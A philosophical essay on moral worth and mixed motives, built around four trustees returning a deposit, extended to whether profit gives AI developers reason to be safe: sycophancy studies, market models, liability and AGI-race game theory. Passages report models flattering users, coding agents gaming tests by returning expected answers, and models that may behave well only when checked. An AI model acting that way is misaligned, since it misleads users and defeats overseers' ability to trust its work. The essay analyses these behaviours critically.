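Paulina Sliwa holds that an act has moral worth only if the agent does it because it is right and also knows that it is right. Johnson King accepts the first condition and rejects the second. In her view, it is enough to try to do right and succeed, where trying includes making an effort to find out what is right.

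### Four trustees

To compare these accounts, suppose that four trustees each return a deposit to rich, idle heirs.

- Ada returns it because the heirs would sue her.
- Ben returns it because it is theirs. His friends have persuaded him that a father in need ought to keep such money, so he is ashamed of being soft.
- Clara knows that returning it is right, and does so for that reason.
- David also wants to do right. He has thought hard about the heirs' claim and his own hungry children, and he is still unsure, but his best guess is that he should give the money back.

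Sliwa would credit only Clara, since David guessed correctly without knowing. Johnson King would credit both Clara and David, and Herman probably would too. None of the three would credit Ben. Arpaly and Markovits would, but Clara and David are harder cases for them. According to Johnson King, Markovits denies credit to people who are moved only by the thought that an act is right. Clara probably has another motive too, like Michonne in *From duty for the right reasons* (2018), who wants both to save some villagers and to do the right thing.

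Nobody gives Ada any credit, and better courts would not change this. Arpaly imagines a world in which an invisible hand makes the profit motive reliably produce right acts. She thinks the shopkeeper's honesty would still be accidental there, just as it is an accident that someone who reads *Lolita* for the scandal reads a great novel. So "accident" has two meanings in this debate. Herman considers the shopkeeper's honesty accidental because his circumstances could change, while Arpaly considers it accidental because what attracts him to fair prices has nothing to do with what makes them right, which would be true even if his circumstances could never change.

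An ethical egoist could use Arpaly's account to defend Ada. If egoism were true, returning the money would be right because it served Ada's interests, and she returned it for that reason, so she would deserve full credit. The account therefore can't refute egoism, because it counts against Ada only if we already think she ought to return the money because it belongs to the heirs.

### Credit and reliability

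A client wants her heirs to get their money, and she may not care which trustee deserves credit. An effective threat of punishment may do more than good motives to ensure that the heirs are paid.

Suppose that 2 deposits in every 100 are secret. Ada keeps those and returns the other 98. Clara means well but gambles. When she is short of money she borrows from her clients' deposits, always intending to pay the money back, and she fails to repay 10 deposits in 100, secret or not. A client who knew only this should choose Ada. But if 20 deposits in 100 were secret, Ada would return 80 while Clara would still return 90. Neither woman's character would have changed, because Ada's reliability depends on how many deposits are secret, and Clara's on how often she is tempted.

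Arpaly accepts that good people can be less reliable than bad ones. She says a crooked lawyer may be better at returning borrowed books promptly than someone who campaigns all her life for global justice. In her view, people deserve more credit the more deeply they care about what makes an act right. Clara cares enough to return most of the money but not enough to stay away from the card table, so she earns some credit for the deposits she returns, though less than someone who would have stayed away.

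How often people act well is also poor evidence of how much they care. Arpaly describes a teacher called Steve who has not missed a class in twenty-six years. This is to his credit if it comes from devotion to his students, but not if he simply never misses work and would have been just as punctual managing children in an unsafe fireworks factory. A fair-weather friend can also stay loyal for many years if the friendship never becomes difficult.

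### How far good conduct has to extend

A reliability figure such as 98 in 100 means little without a description of the circumstances it covers. In *The Robust Demands of the Good* (2015), Philip Pettit argues that some of the most important things people give each other depend on what they would do in circumstances that may never arise. If someone helps you move house but would have abandoned you had it been less convenient, he has given you help but not friendship. Pettit similarly argues that honesty requires more than telling the truth when it suits you.

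Someone can be your friend even if they wouldn't help you cover up a crime. Similarly, a client needs a trustee who will be honest in the circumstances her heirs might plausibly face, not in every possible one, and she should worry most about those in which they would lose most. If the heirs know about the money and can afford a lawyer, Ada will do. If the client may die without telling them, she needs somebody who would return the money unprompted. She probably doesn't need to know what the trustee would do if a prince threatened to hang him.

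Giving people credit only if they would have done right in every circumstance would also be too strict. Almost anyone would give up a deposit under torture, but that hardly shows that returning it on an ordinary day is right only by accident. People seem to deserve credit only if they would still have done right without the personal benefit, at least when the sacrifice was bearable. Ada fails this test, but Clara passes it on days when she hasn't been gambling.

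Pettit's political philosophy gives a reason not to rely too heavily on goodwill. He argues that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could change his mind. A client who depends entirely on Clara's conscience is in a slightly similar position. A court that punishes theft protects the client even if Clara's goodwill fails, though this protection depends on somebody discovering the theft.

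### The butcher's customers

Adam Smith thought that people in a commercial society have little choice but to rely on each other's self-interest. In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), he wrote that we expect our dinner from the butcher, the brewer and the baker because of "their regard to their own interest", not their benevolence. He reasoned that we constantly need help from many people, while a whole life is barely long enough to make a few friends. He added that only a beggar chooses to depend chiefly on other people's benevolence.

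Consequentialists judge acts by their results, so they can say more generally that a person's motive makes no difference to whether his act is right. Good meat is equally nourishing whatever the butcher's motive for selling it, and a kind butcher who forgets to order any doesn't help hungry people. John Stuart Mill held this view, but he also thought that motive makes a great difference to what we should think of the person. Arpaly points out that these claims are consistent. A utilitarian can think that giving to Oxfam is right because it helps people, and still admire a donor who gives out of compassion more than one who gives because her accountant told her to.

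The customers have a practical reason to care about the butcher's motive, because it may help them predict what he will do next. Suppose he discovers a cheap powder that makes old meat look and taste fresh but damages the kidneys, so slowly that nobody would ever connect the illness with his shop. A selfish butcher and a conscientious one could both have sold good meat for twenty years, since neither had the powder. Once they have it, only the selfish one will harm his customers. A consequentialist can accept this, because here the motive matters only as a guide to future conduct.

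Smith's argument is also stronger for some parts of a bargain than for others. In a passage on the Victorian Web, John Ruskin says that whether employers and labourers have the same interests depends on the circumstances. Both want the work done properly and sold at a just price, but when they divide the profits, one may or may not gain at the other's expense. An employer who pays so little that his men fall ill harms himself too, but it doesn't follow that he gains by paying them well. Similarly, the butcher's interest may ensure that the meat is edible without ensuring that the scales are accurate.

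It is also unclear how well motives predict conduct. Arpaly cites psychological experiments as evidence that even deep and lasting moral concern doesn't make behavior very predictable, and notes that soldiers who are brave in battle may be terrified of public speaking. In familiar circumstances, a customer can probably predict the butcher's conduct better from what he stands to lose than from his character. Knowing his character helps more when he has nothing to lose, but even then a conscientious butcher may use the powder because he doesn't know it is harmful.

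### Mixed motives

Each trustee so far has had a single kind of motive, but people usually have several. Someone may return a deposit because it is right and also because she wants the heirs' business. Finlay thinks that no motive can be both moral and self-interested, but he accepts that one act can have motives of both kinds.

Kant seems to say that an act has moral worth only when a person does it from duty alone, which would deny credit to almost everyone. Richard Henson suggested that Kant might have had two ideas of moral worth, only one of which requires that no other motive favor the act. Herman called this proposal serious and plausible but argued instead that other motives don't take away an act's moral worth as long as the agent doesn't treat them as grounds for choosing it.

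She also thinks that the motive of duty mostly rules actions out rather than prompting them. It resembles a wish to economise, which doesn't make you want a car but does stop you buying an extravagant one. A trustee can want to get rich and still check whether each plan would be wrong. Unlike the wish to economise, duty can also move the trustee to act on its own, for example when she has to return a deposit and gains nothing by it.

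One way to sort out mixed motives is to imagine removing each in turn. If the trustee would still return the money with no prospect of further business, her honesty doesn't depend on profit, even if she is delighted to get the business. But if she would return it for profit without any sense of duty, and wouldn't return it without the profit, she will behave like Ada when no one else knows about the money, however sincerely she talks about duty.

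In other cases neither motive is enough by itself. Suppose a trustee must give up something worth 10 to her to return a deposit, and duty and future business each count for 6 with her. Together they outweigh the loss, so she returns the money. An egoist in her position would need future business worth more than 10, but she needs only more than 4. A modest sense of duty can therefore make her honest in many situations where profit alone would fall short, even though it would not keep her honest if the profit disappeared. This assumes that the two motives add up. If being paid to be honest makes her care less about honesty for its own sake, the total will be smaller.

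### Why conduct seldom reveals the motive

A thought experiment can easily remove one motive, but in life the trustee usually has both, and a client sees only that she returned the money. Kant thought that the agent herself might not know which motive moved her. Moran (2025), in *Self-Love, Egoism, and the Distinctness of Persons*, cites his warning that a hidden fear of disgrace, or of some other danger, may always have influenced an act that seems to come from duty alone. Kant argues that experience can't prove that a cause is absent, only that we don't perceive it.

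It is easy to be cynical about motives, since no amount of good conduct can prove that a selfish one was absent. But Moran points out that the claim that everybody always acts selfishly is very strong and needs strong evidence. Hume had noticed that people will ruin themselves for revenge. Moran thinks it arbitrary to accept that someone can want another person's harm for its own sake while insisting that nobody can want another person's good in the same way. He also suspects that vanity makes cynicism popular, because people who admit to selfish motives at least avoid being accused of moral posturing.

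Suppose a client thinks her trustee is equally likely to be dutiful or self-interested. Either kind of trustee would return an ordinary deposit, so seeing him return one, or even a thousand, should leave her estimate at 50 per cent. Then she learns that he returned a secret deposit. If a dutiful trustee would do this nine times in ten and a self-interested one only one time in ten, she should now put the probability that he is dutiful at 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1), or 90 per cent.

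We can tell which of the two motives an agent acted on only if the right act would leave him worse off, counting everything he can expect to follow from it. He must also know this, because a man who wrongly expects a reward may return the money to get it. Other motives, such as affection for the heirs or fear of being caught, must be too weak to explain what he did. The psychologist Daniel Batson designed his experiments on helping along these lines.

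Such cases are hard to find outside a laboratory, partly because people seldom hear about secret good deeds. If the client has heard about the deposit, the trustee may have guessed that she would. Suppose a self-interested trustee who expected the story to spread would return the money six times in ten. The client's estimate should then be only 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6), or 60 per cent. The best evidence comes from deeds the agent had good reason to think nobody would discover, or from people who were about to die or retire and had no further use for a good name, though even a dying man may want people to admire him after his death.

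A large sacrifice may simply be a larger investment than a small one, although it looks more convincing. Suppose a trustee publicly returns $10,000 that he could safely have kept, and the publicity brings him an extra $2,000 a year. He recovers the money in five years. Someone who knew only about the $10,000 might think him a saint. A cynic who pointed to the extra business might also be wrong about his motives, since a dutiful trustee would have attracted the same clients. People who argue about the motives of AI executives face the same difficulty whenever a costly decision also improves a company's reputation.

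The sacrifice can be informative even if the motive was selfish. A trustee who planned to run off with his clients' money next spring would not have given up $10,000 to attract business over the next five years. His clients can reasonably infer that he expects to stay in business and wants people to keep trusting him, but they can't tell what he would do with a deposit he was certain nobody else knew about.

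## Where profit gives AI developers a reason to be safe

A developer that cared only about money would still try to prevent faults that drive its customers away, just as a selfish trustee will return money that the heirs know about.

*Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* (Kahn, 2025) describes how Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, let a model run the vending machines at its San Francisco headquarters. The model told employees to pay into an account that didn't exist, offered them all a 25 per cent discount although they were nearly all of its customers, and stocked cubes of tungsten. A shop owner wouldn't pay for such a manager. To sell it, Anthropic would have to get it to do what the owner wanted, and alignment research also tries to get models to do what people intend.

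### The case for safety as a product

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Kahn that the company had found "synergies" between its safety research and building models that businesses want. Kate Jensen, who runs Anthropic's operations in the Americas, said many customers choose Claude because they trust it to follow instructions and not to make things up. A manager at the software company Salesforce said its customers, especially in finance and health care, had pushed it to work more closely with Anthropic because they thought Claude was more secure.

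The commercial argument gets stronger as models take on longer jobs. Suppose an office pays $100 to have a report written by hand. An AI agent can write it for $10, but checking it takes $60 worth of someone's time, so the office saves $30. If the agent became reliable enough for the office to check only one report in four, checking would cost an average of $15 per report and the office would save $75. The developer could then charge much more for the agent, even though it would be no cleverer. The office would save just as much at first if the agent only seemed reliable, so this argument works best where people soon discover mistakes.

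Amodei also thinks that selling to businesses gives a developer better incentives than selling to consumers. Consumer companies often make money from advertising, which gives them a reason to make their products addictive. A business that pays for finished work doesn't want its staff to spend longer chatting with the AI.

Anthropic's sales are some evidence that safety and profit are compatible. Kahn reports that in 2025 Anthropic told investors it had earned $3.1 billion from businesses building on its models, compared with $2.9 billion for OpenAI. But Claude was also among the best models at writing code, which is why the design company Figma chose it for one product. Some customers may not have cared whether it was safe. The executives who credit safety for the sales also have an interest in saying so.

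### The race to the top

Anthropic hopes that its success will force other developers to follow its lead on safety. As *Don't rely on a race to the top* describes the idea, a developer shows that it can lead the industry while putting safety first, customers come to expect this, and its rivals have to match it. One of Anthropic's founders has called starting such a race central to the company's mission.

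Competition of this kind gets some faults fixed. When customers complain that they can't trust a model, its developer hurries to repair it, and once one developer has a solution, its rivals need one too. *Don't rely on a race to the top* quotes a chief executive promising on a Sunday that some fixes would arrive that day.

The race is slower where customers have less to complain about. Anthropic often cites its safety framework, a policy on how it will handle dangerous capabilities, as an example that others have followed, but Meta didn't publish one until 17 months later. *Two Anthropics* (Dubach, 2026) adds that similar frameworks don't prove that Anthropic caused a race to the top, since all the developers faced similar pressure from regulators. Better evidence would be a safety practice that no regulator was asking for and that rivals copied soon after it won customers.

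Although a customer needs only one careful developer to buy from, everyone else's safety depends on all developers being careful enough. *Don't rely on a race to the top* therefore argues for minimum standards in addition to competition, and notes that Anthropic doesn't seem to have claimed that competition is sufficient. Competition can also make developers less careful. For example, Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a dangerous model.

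### Safety as a business of its own

Some people want more safety research done for profit, including by new companies that would sell it to developers and their customers. Charities depend on a few donors, and when the FTX Future Fund collapsed in 2022, many safety projects lost money they had been counting on. A company with paying customers also finds out quickly whether its tools are useful. Computer security became a large industry in much the same way, after break-ins became expensive for the companies that suffered them.

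The main objection is that customers pay to solve their own problems. A bank will buy a tool that stops its chatbot from revealing account numbers, but it has little reason to fund research into whether some future model might deceive its developer, because most of the benefit would go to other people. The founders of a safety company may then gradually shift to whatever sells, and each step will seem reasonable at the time. A large developer has the same problem when money is short, since research that may be useful in ten years is easier to cut than the team that fixes this week's complaints.

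The objection doesn't show that safety companies are a bad idea. They can meet existing demand for safety work, but somebody else has to create demand for the rest of that work, for example by making developers liable for the harm they cause.

### Who pays for a safer model

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) analyses mathematically how much safety a market will pay for. One provider develops an AI model, and several competing firms build it into their products. In Tsoy's example, the firms are travel agencies with chatbots. If a chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency suffers reputational damage or a fine from a regulator. In the basic version of the analysis, the provider pays nothing for such accidents.

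The companies make their choices in four stages:

1. The provider decides how much safety data to collect and train its model on.
2. Each agency bargains with the provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each agency decides how much safety training to add, using its own data.
4. The agencies decide how much to sell and compete for customers.

Everyone looks ahead, so Tsoy starts with the last stage and works backwards. An agency's cost of serving one customer is

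*c* = *a* + *b*/*N*^β,

where *N* is the effective amount of safety data behind its chatbot. The cost would be *a* with a perfectly trained model. The number *b* measures how expensive accidents are, and β measures how quickly more data prevents them. If *a* is $2, *b* is $1 and β is 0.5, the cost is $2.10 with 100 pieces of data, $2.05 with 400 and $2.025 with 1,600. The agency needs four times as much data each time it wants to halve the cost of accidents, so at some point it will stop.

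The effective amount of data is *N* = *k* + *n*^ρ, where *k* is the agency's own data, *n* is the provider's, and ρ is between 0 and 1. The provider's data count for less because they are less relevant to travel, but they help every agency, whereas an agency's own data help only that agency.

Let *A* be the profit an agency loses for each dollar added to its cost per customer, and λ the price of a piece of data. The agency chooses *k* to minimise *Ab*/*N*^β + λ*k*. Setting the derivative to zero gives

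*N* = (β*bA*/λ)^(1/(1+β)).

Each agency therefore adds its own data to the provider's until the total reaches this amount, and adds none if the provider's data already exceeds it.

Competition makes the agencies invest more than would maximise the industry's total profit. An agency with lower costs can take business from its rivals, which is a gain for the agency but not for the industry as a whole. In Tsoy's formulas, *A* is larger for a competing agency than for the whole industry by a factor of (2 + γ(*m* − 2))/(2 − γ), where *m* is the number of agencies and γ, between 0 and 1, measures how similar their products are. With five agencies, γ = 0.5 and β = 0.5, the factor is about 2.3, and each agency aims for about 1.76 times as much effective data as would maximise their joint profit.

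That may still be too little for everyone else. In the same example, the agencies aim for about 4 per cent less than would be best for the industry and its consumers together. Tsoy's main measure of consumer welfare also leaves out any direct harm to consumers from accidents. Adding competitors does not always help, because each agency then has a smaller business to protect and so has less reason to invest.

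A safer model is worth more to the agencies, so the provider can charge them more for it, but it has to bargain over the gain and gets only part of it. If ρ is 0.5 and the provider charges a flat subscription and has half the bargaining power, it will collect only a quarter of the data that would maximise the industry's profit, as long as the agencies still find it worthwhile to add their own. The agencies would be better off if they all paid the provider to collect more data, but each negotiates its fee separately.

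In this example the shortfall wastes money without making the chatbots less safe, because every agency pays to train away the same faults. The chatbots can end up less safe if the provider should have done more of this training than any agency would do alone.

Tsoy's model covers toxic language, bad advice and other faults that become steadily rarer with more training, and it excludes catastrophic risks. It assumes that accidents cost the agencies money, which is true only if somebody notices them.

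### Do customers want an honest model?

Customers may not want some faults removed. Language models tend to flatter users and agree with them even when the users are wrong, which researchers call sycophancy. If users enjoy it, a developer that made its model more honest by training sycophancy away would satisfy its customers less.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested this in two experiments with 1,604 people (*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, 2025). In one, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a model that either took their side or didn't. In the other, people read a model's advice about an imaginary quarrel. In both, people rated the sycophantic answers 9 per cent higher for quality, trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. The sycophantic answers also made them surer that they had been in the right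 and less willing to apologise or make amends. The version published in *Science* in March 2026 reports three experiments with 2,405 people.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a more direct test. In it, 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging system, then chose one to continue with. Of these, 54.6 per cent chose the sycophantic system, compared with the third expected by chance. They were especially likely to say that their choice had understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

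Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found instead that people slightly preferred the less sycophantic chatbot. In March 2026 they gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each, such as how to invest some money or how much of $3 to give to a stranger. Before some of these decisions, participants talked for a few minutes with either an ordinary chatbot or one with an extra instruction to help them feel confident in the choice they were leaning towards. On a five-point scale, participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, though this difference was only marginally significant.

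The results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers compared different things. Conlon and Schwardmann tested whether people want more flattery than they already get. Their ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, with 62 per cent of the points it raised supporting what the user was inclined to do, compared with 77 per cent for the more sycophantic version. Cheng and colleagues tested whether people would accept less flattery, by comparing a model about as sycophantic as commercial ones with a less sycophantic model.

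Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared the ordinary version of a model with versions instructed to be objective, mildly sycophantic or very sycophantic. Two hundred people each discussed political questions with one of the four versions, and another 198 each used one to improve emails they had written. Users found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and trusted it less than the ordinary one. But they didn't rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the ordinary one. In a test where someone kept insisting on a wrong answer, the objective version was right 82 per cent of the time, the ordinary one 60 per cent and the very sycophantic one 9 per cent.

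Developers therefore seem to have little commercial reason to make their models more sycophantic, but some reason not to make them much less sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that the current level may be close to what users like best. They also found that sycophancy at this level did less harm than most experts expected. Although the ordinary chatbot flattered people, it tended to move them away from their first inclination and made them more accurate on questions with a right answer. They caution that the results may differ for subjects closer to people's identity or pride, and a quarrel with a friend is such a subject.

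Making a model more capable may also increase sales more than making it more flattering. The same participants rated the newer of two OpenAI models 0.18 points more useful than the older one and were 5.6 percentage points more likely to want to use it again. Both differences were much larger than the effects of extra sycophancy. None of these experiments followed paying customers over months, so they don't show how many would cancel a subscription because a model disagreed with them.

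### Paying for a promise of security

People may be more willing to pay for safety when they could lose money without it. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026) offered 610 people a choice between a standard basket of products worth 20 coins and a basket worth 35 coins that an AI system had chosen for them (50 coins were worth a dollar). To get the better basket, they had to share personal data, which might leak to a seller's pricing algorithm and raise a later price by 30 coins. They could then bid for a label that identified secure systems, which removed this risk in a second round.

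The label could never be worth more than 15 coins in money, because anyone could take the standard basket and lose only 15 coins. People who had used the AI bid 17.7 coins on average, compared with 13.6 among those who had not. Erlei and colleagues conclude that people are willing to pay for proof that their data are safe.

The bids are weaker evidence than they look. Participants could bid anything from 0 to 30 coins, so someone who had no idea what the label was worth and picked a number in the middle would also have bid about 15. Bids were also similar in a comparison group whose data couldn't leak and whose extra charge came from a lottery, so participants seem to have been paying mainly to avoid the charge. But participants who learned their data had leaked then raised their bids by about 3 coins, while those who lost the lottery didn't.

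The experiment gives secure developers a better reason to prove that they are secure. When participants knew that the chance of a leak was 30 per cent, about half used the AI, whether or not their data were at risk. When they knew only that the chance was between 10 and 50 per cent, 56 per cent of the lottery group used it, but only 34 per cent of those whose age, gender and income a leak would reveal. A developer with good security can therefore lose customers because they can't tell how good its security is.

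A careful developer would gain from a trustworthy label, but a careless one would gain even more from a label it didn't deserve. The label in the experiment was always accurate, but Erlei and colleagues note that Apple's privacy labels don't always match what apps do with people's data.

### Do responsible companies make more money?

Researchers have long asked whether companies in general profit from behaving well. Marc Orlitzky, Frank Schmidt and Sara Rynes (2003), in *Corporate Social and Financial Performance*, combined 52 studies and found an average correlation of 0.18 between social and financial performance, or 0.36 after correcting for measurement error. Joshua Margolis, Hillary Anger Elfenbein and James Walsh (2009), in *Does It Pay to Be Good... And Does It Matter?*, combined 251 studies and found an average correlation of only 0.13.

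These correlations are small. If both kinds of performance follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.13 means that a company in the more responsible half has about a 54 per cent chance of being in the more profitable half. At 0.36, the chance is about 62 per cent. *ESG and Financial Performance* (Gunnar Friede, Timo Busch and Alexander Bassen, 2015) reviewed more than 2,000 studies and reported that about 90 per cent found no negative relationship, but that figure includes studies that found no relationship.

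Even a strong correlation between acting responsibly and making a profit would not show that responsibility causes profit. Profitable companies can afford to be generous, so the profit may come first. An AI developer that has just raised billions of dollars can hire a hundred safety researchers, and if it then prospers, they may have had little to do with it. Competent managers may also be the reason a company both avoids scandals and makes money. And when studies measure responsibility by reputation, a company may get a good score partly because people admire its success.

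Margolis and his colleagues found that the link between responsibility and profit was among the strongest when researchers measured responsibility by known misconduct. Companies that get caught tend to do worse, as the shopkeeper would if parents learned he had overcharged their children. But a company whose misconduct stays secret looks responsible in the data, so any profit it earns makes responsibility look profitable.

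Caroline Flammer (2015) avoided some of these problems by comparing companies whose shareholders had narrowly approved a proposal on social responsibility with companies where such a proposal had narrowly failed. The two groups should have been much alike before the vote, but the companies that approved the proposals did better afterwards in both share price and accounting performance. This is good evidence that some responsible policies pay. But the study covered only proposals that about half the shareholders supported, so it provides little evidence about a safety measure that would make a developer lose its lead or most of a year's revenue.

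### Ordinary faults and harder ones

The business case for safety is strongest for faults that harm paying customers and that they can notice, such as ignored instructions, invented facts, leaked data and deleted files. It also covers some misuse, because a bank would be embarrassed if its chatbot explained how to make a weapon, even if none of its customers was hurt. Kahn reports that many businesses think Claude is harder to talk into such answers. The case is much weaker for faults that users don't notice or even like, and for harm to people who aren't customers.

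Work on ordinary faults may also help with the harder problem of controlling a very capable model that has its own aims and behaves well only while people are checking. Coding agents sometimes cheat by writing a program that just returns the answers a test expects. Customers hate this, so developers have a commercial reason to study why models cheat and how to catch them. Some of the same methods, such as examining a model's internals or using a second model to monitor it, could reveal more dangerous kinds of deception. Businesses will also want to leave agents unsupervised for longer, so they should be willing to pay more for models that behave well when nobody is watching.

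But if a developer trains a model until customers stop catching it cheating, the model may have learned not to cheat at all, or just not to cheat where people look. Customers would pay the same for either model until the difference showed, just as a client would pay the same for an honest trustee and a selfish one with identical records. Training on users' approval could even make this problem worse, since Naveed and Fain's participants were less satisfied with the version that stood by correct answers.

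A developer working for profit also stops work on a fault when removing it would cost more than customers would pay. Suppose a model does a billion jobs a year, and a fault ruins one job in a million, at a cost to the customer of $1,000. Those thousand failures cost customers $1 million a year. A developer interested only in profit would spend no more than that to remove the fault, even if one of the failures might do $1 billion of damage to somebody else.

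## Where profit and safety part

A developer may be judging its own interest correctly when it leaves a fault in place because its customers won't pay to remove it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. A model that makes the news slightly less reliable may harm millions of readers, none of them badly enough to sue. A mistake that a model makes in a building's design may not show for ten years, long after the model has been taken off the market. Fraud victims usually don't know which model wrote the letters that deceived them.

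Profit and safety can also conflict when the risk is an enormous accident that everybody would notice. Suppose a developer is about to release a model that has a 2 per cent chance of causing such an accident, and three more months of testing would cut the chance to 1 per cent. The accident would cost the developer at most $60 billion, which is everything it has, and would cost other people $1 trillion.

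The delay removes one percentage point of risk, so it is worth 0.01 × $60 billion = $0.6 billion to the developer and 0.01 × $1,060 billion = $10.6 billion to everyone, including the developer. If the delay costs $0.4 billion, the developer will wait out of self-interest. If it costs $1 billion, waiting leaves the developer $0.4 billion worse off on average, though the delay is worth more than ten times its cost to everyone together. At any cost between $0.6 billion and $10.6 billion, waiting is right but against the developer's interest, assuming that the right act is the one with the best expected results. Someone who thinks nobody may gamble with strangers' lives for money might demand the delay at an even higher cost.

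A delay may also cost the developer more than it costs the world. Suppose the developer loses $1 billion because customers go to a rival, and the rival earns $0.8 billion of that. The combined loss is only $0.2 billion, but the developer considers the full $1 billion when deciding whether to delay. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also notes that a company that holds a model back for more tests may lose market share to less cautious competitors. If the rival's model is just as dangerous, the delay may not even prevent the accident.

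### What a court cannot collect

Making the developer pay for the harm it does would not fully solve the problem, because it has only $60 billion. If it had to pay all of the $1,000 billion, it would have the same reason to delay as everyone else. As it is, the victims could recover at most 6 per cent of their losses.

Liability helps up to that limit. Suppose the accident would cost the developer $20 billion in lost business without lawsuits. The threat of damages could raise its loss to $60 billion, and so raise the value of the delay from $0.2 billion to $0.6 billion. Beyond that point, the developer has no financial reason to limit the harm it does. It would pay nothing for a safeguard that reduced the harm to others from $1,000 billion to $100 billion, because it would go bankrupt either way.

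A developer that is already in financial trouble has less to lose, so the threat of a lawsuit deters it less. The victims might also collect far less than $60 billion, because much of a young company's value depends on investors' hopes for its future. An accident would destroy that value, hurting shareholders without compensating anybody. This follows from how bankruptcy works and applies to any company that can do more damage than it can pay for.

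Some shareholders would lose more than their stake in the developer. A pension fund that owns shares in every large company would bear part of the $1,000 billion through its other holdings, so it might well prefer the delay. Founders and employees whose wealth is mostly in the developer have less reason to agree, and they may have more say over the release date.

### Executives would be in the accident too

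Bankruptcy can't protect a chief executive from an accident that kills him, so he has a reason for caution that the company's accounts leave out, and it may be a strong one. Suppose he owns a tenth of the developer. If the delay costs $1 billion, his share of the cost is $100 million and his share of the $0.6 billion benefit is $60 million, so waiting leaves him $40 million worse off. Many rich people would pay that to cut their chance of dying from 2 per cent to 1 per cent.

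If he would pay $200 million, he will accept a delay that costs the company up to $2.6 billion. That is much better than $0.6 billion but still only about a quarter of $10.6 billion, because he is counting one life and the accident would take many. The figure also holds only if waiting makes him safer, which it may not if a rival fills the gap with an equally dangerous model.

Fear of a rival can even make a developer's interest in survival a reason to hurry. Cowen (2026), in *The correct model of AI CEO behavior*, draws on a forthcoming book by the journalist Kevin Roose about the rivalry between Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. Cowen writes that each of them believes the others can't be trusted with very powerful AI. He thinks it is too cynical to explain their competition by money, because each sincerely believes the world would be best served if his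 own company won. Cowen may be right that they are sincere, but at most one of these three beliefs can be true.

An executive may also hope that advanced AI will cure ageing in time to save his life. A reader made this point in a comment on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an online essay by a philosophy teacher. For someone with that hope, building AI quickly could determine whether he dies of old age or lives more or less for ever. At seventy, he might selfishly accept a risk that his grandchildren would not.

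### A prize of negative value

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) analyses how rivalry affects safety in a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that could do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of getting there first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI.

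If the same total resources are split among more firms, the race to AGI becomes more dangerous. Each firm has more rivals that could finish first, so it puts a larger share of its budget into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe. A firm with one rival has more room for caution than a firm with nine.

The model also has a critical number of firms, above which reaching AGI has a negative expected value for a firm instead of a positive one. Firms race even then. Wioletta Dziuda, quoted by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three researchers work, explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so the firm may as well join in and hope to win.

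An example with invented numbers shows how this could be rational. Suppose AGI is worth $100 billion to the winner if there is no catastrophe, a catastrophe would cost every firm $100 billion, and the chance of catastrophe is 60 per cent. The winner's expected payoff is 0.4 × $100 billion − 0.6 × $100 billion = −$20 billion, so every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI. But if four firms are already racing, a fifth that stays out can expect to lose 0.6 × $100 billion = $60 billion. If it joins and has a one in five chance of winning, it gains 0.2 × 0.4 × $100 billion = $8 billion on average, which reduces its expected loss to $52 billion.

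The firm should join even if its entry raises the chance of catastrophe to 65 per cent, because its expected loss would be $58 billion, less than the $60 billion it would expect to lose by staying out. It would make itself $2 billion better off while adding five percentage points to a risk that everybody bears.

The number of firms also affects whether more money makes the race safer. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that the effect on danger reverses at the critical number of firms. When there are few firms, extra resources may reduce the danger, since each firm can then put more into both speed and safety.

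A selfish firm in this race could have good reason to want a rule that slowed everybody, including itself. If it could convincingly commit to going slower, its rivals should slow down too, and all of them might be better off. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reports on the company's appeals for restraint. The appeals could reflect public spirit or commercial good sense, and they don't by themselves reveal which, just as returning a deposit that the heirs know about doesn't reveal a trustee's motive.

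The finding about the number of firms depends on the firms dividing a fixed pool of resources. If a new firm attracts money that nobody would otherwise have invested in AI, the others won't necessarily have less to spend on safety, though they might still feel more pressed for time.

### Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes this. It models two sides that can each build a superhuman AI or pause. If neither builds, nothing changes. If an AI is built and its makers keep control of it, they gain *W* and the other side loses *W*. With probability *q* they lose control, and both sides lose *D*. If both build, each is equally likely to win. One side's expected payoffs are as follows.

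| | The other side pauses | The other side builds |
|---|---|---|
| **It pauses** | 0 | −(1 − *q*)*W* − *qD* |
| **It builds** | (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD* | −*qD* |

When the other side builds, building is always better, because it at least gives an even chance of winning. When the other side pauses, building is better only if (1 − *q*)*W* is greater than *qD*, which means that

*q* < *W*/(*W* + *D*).

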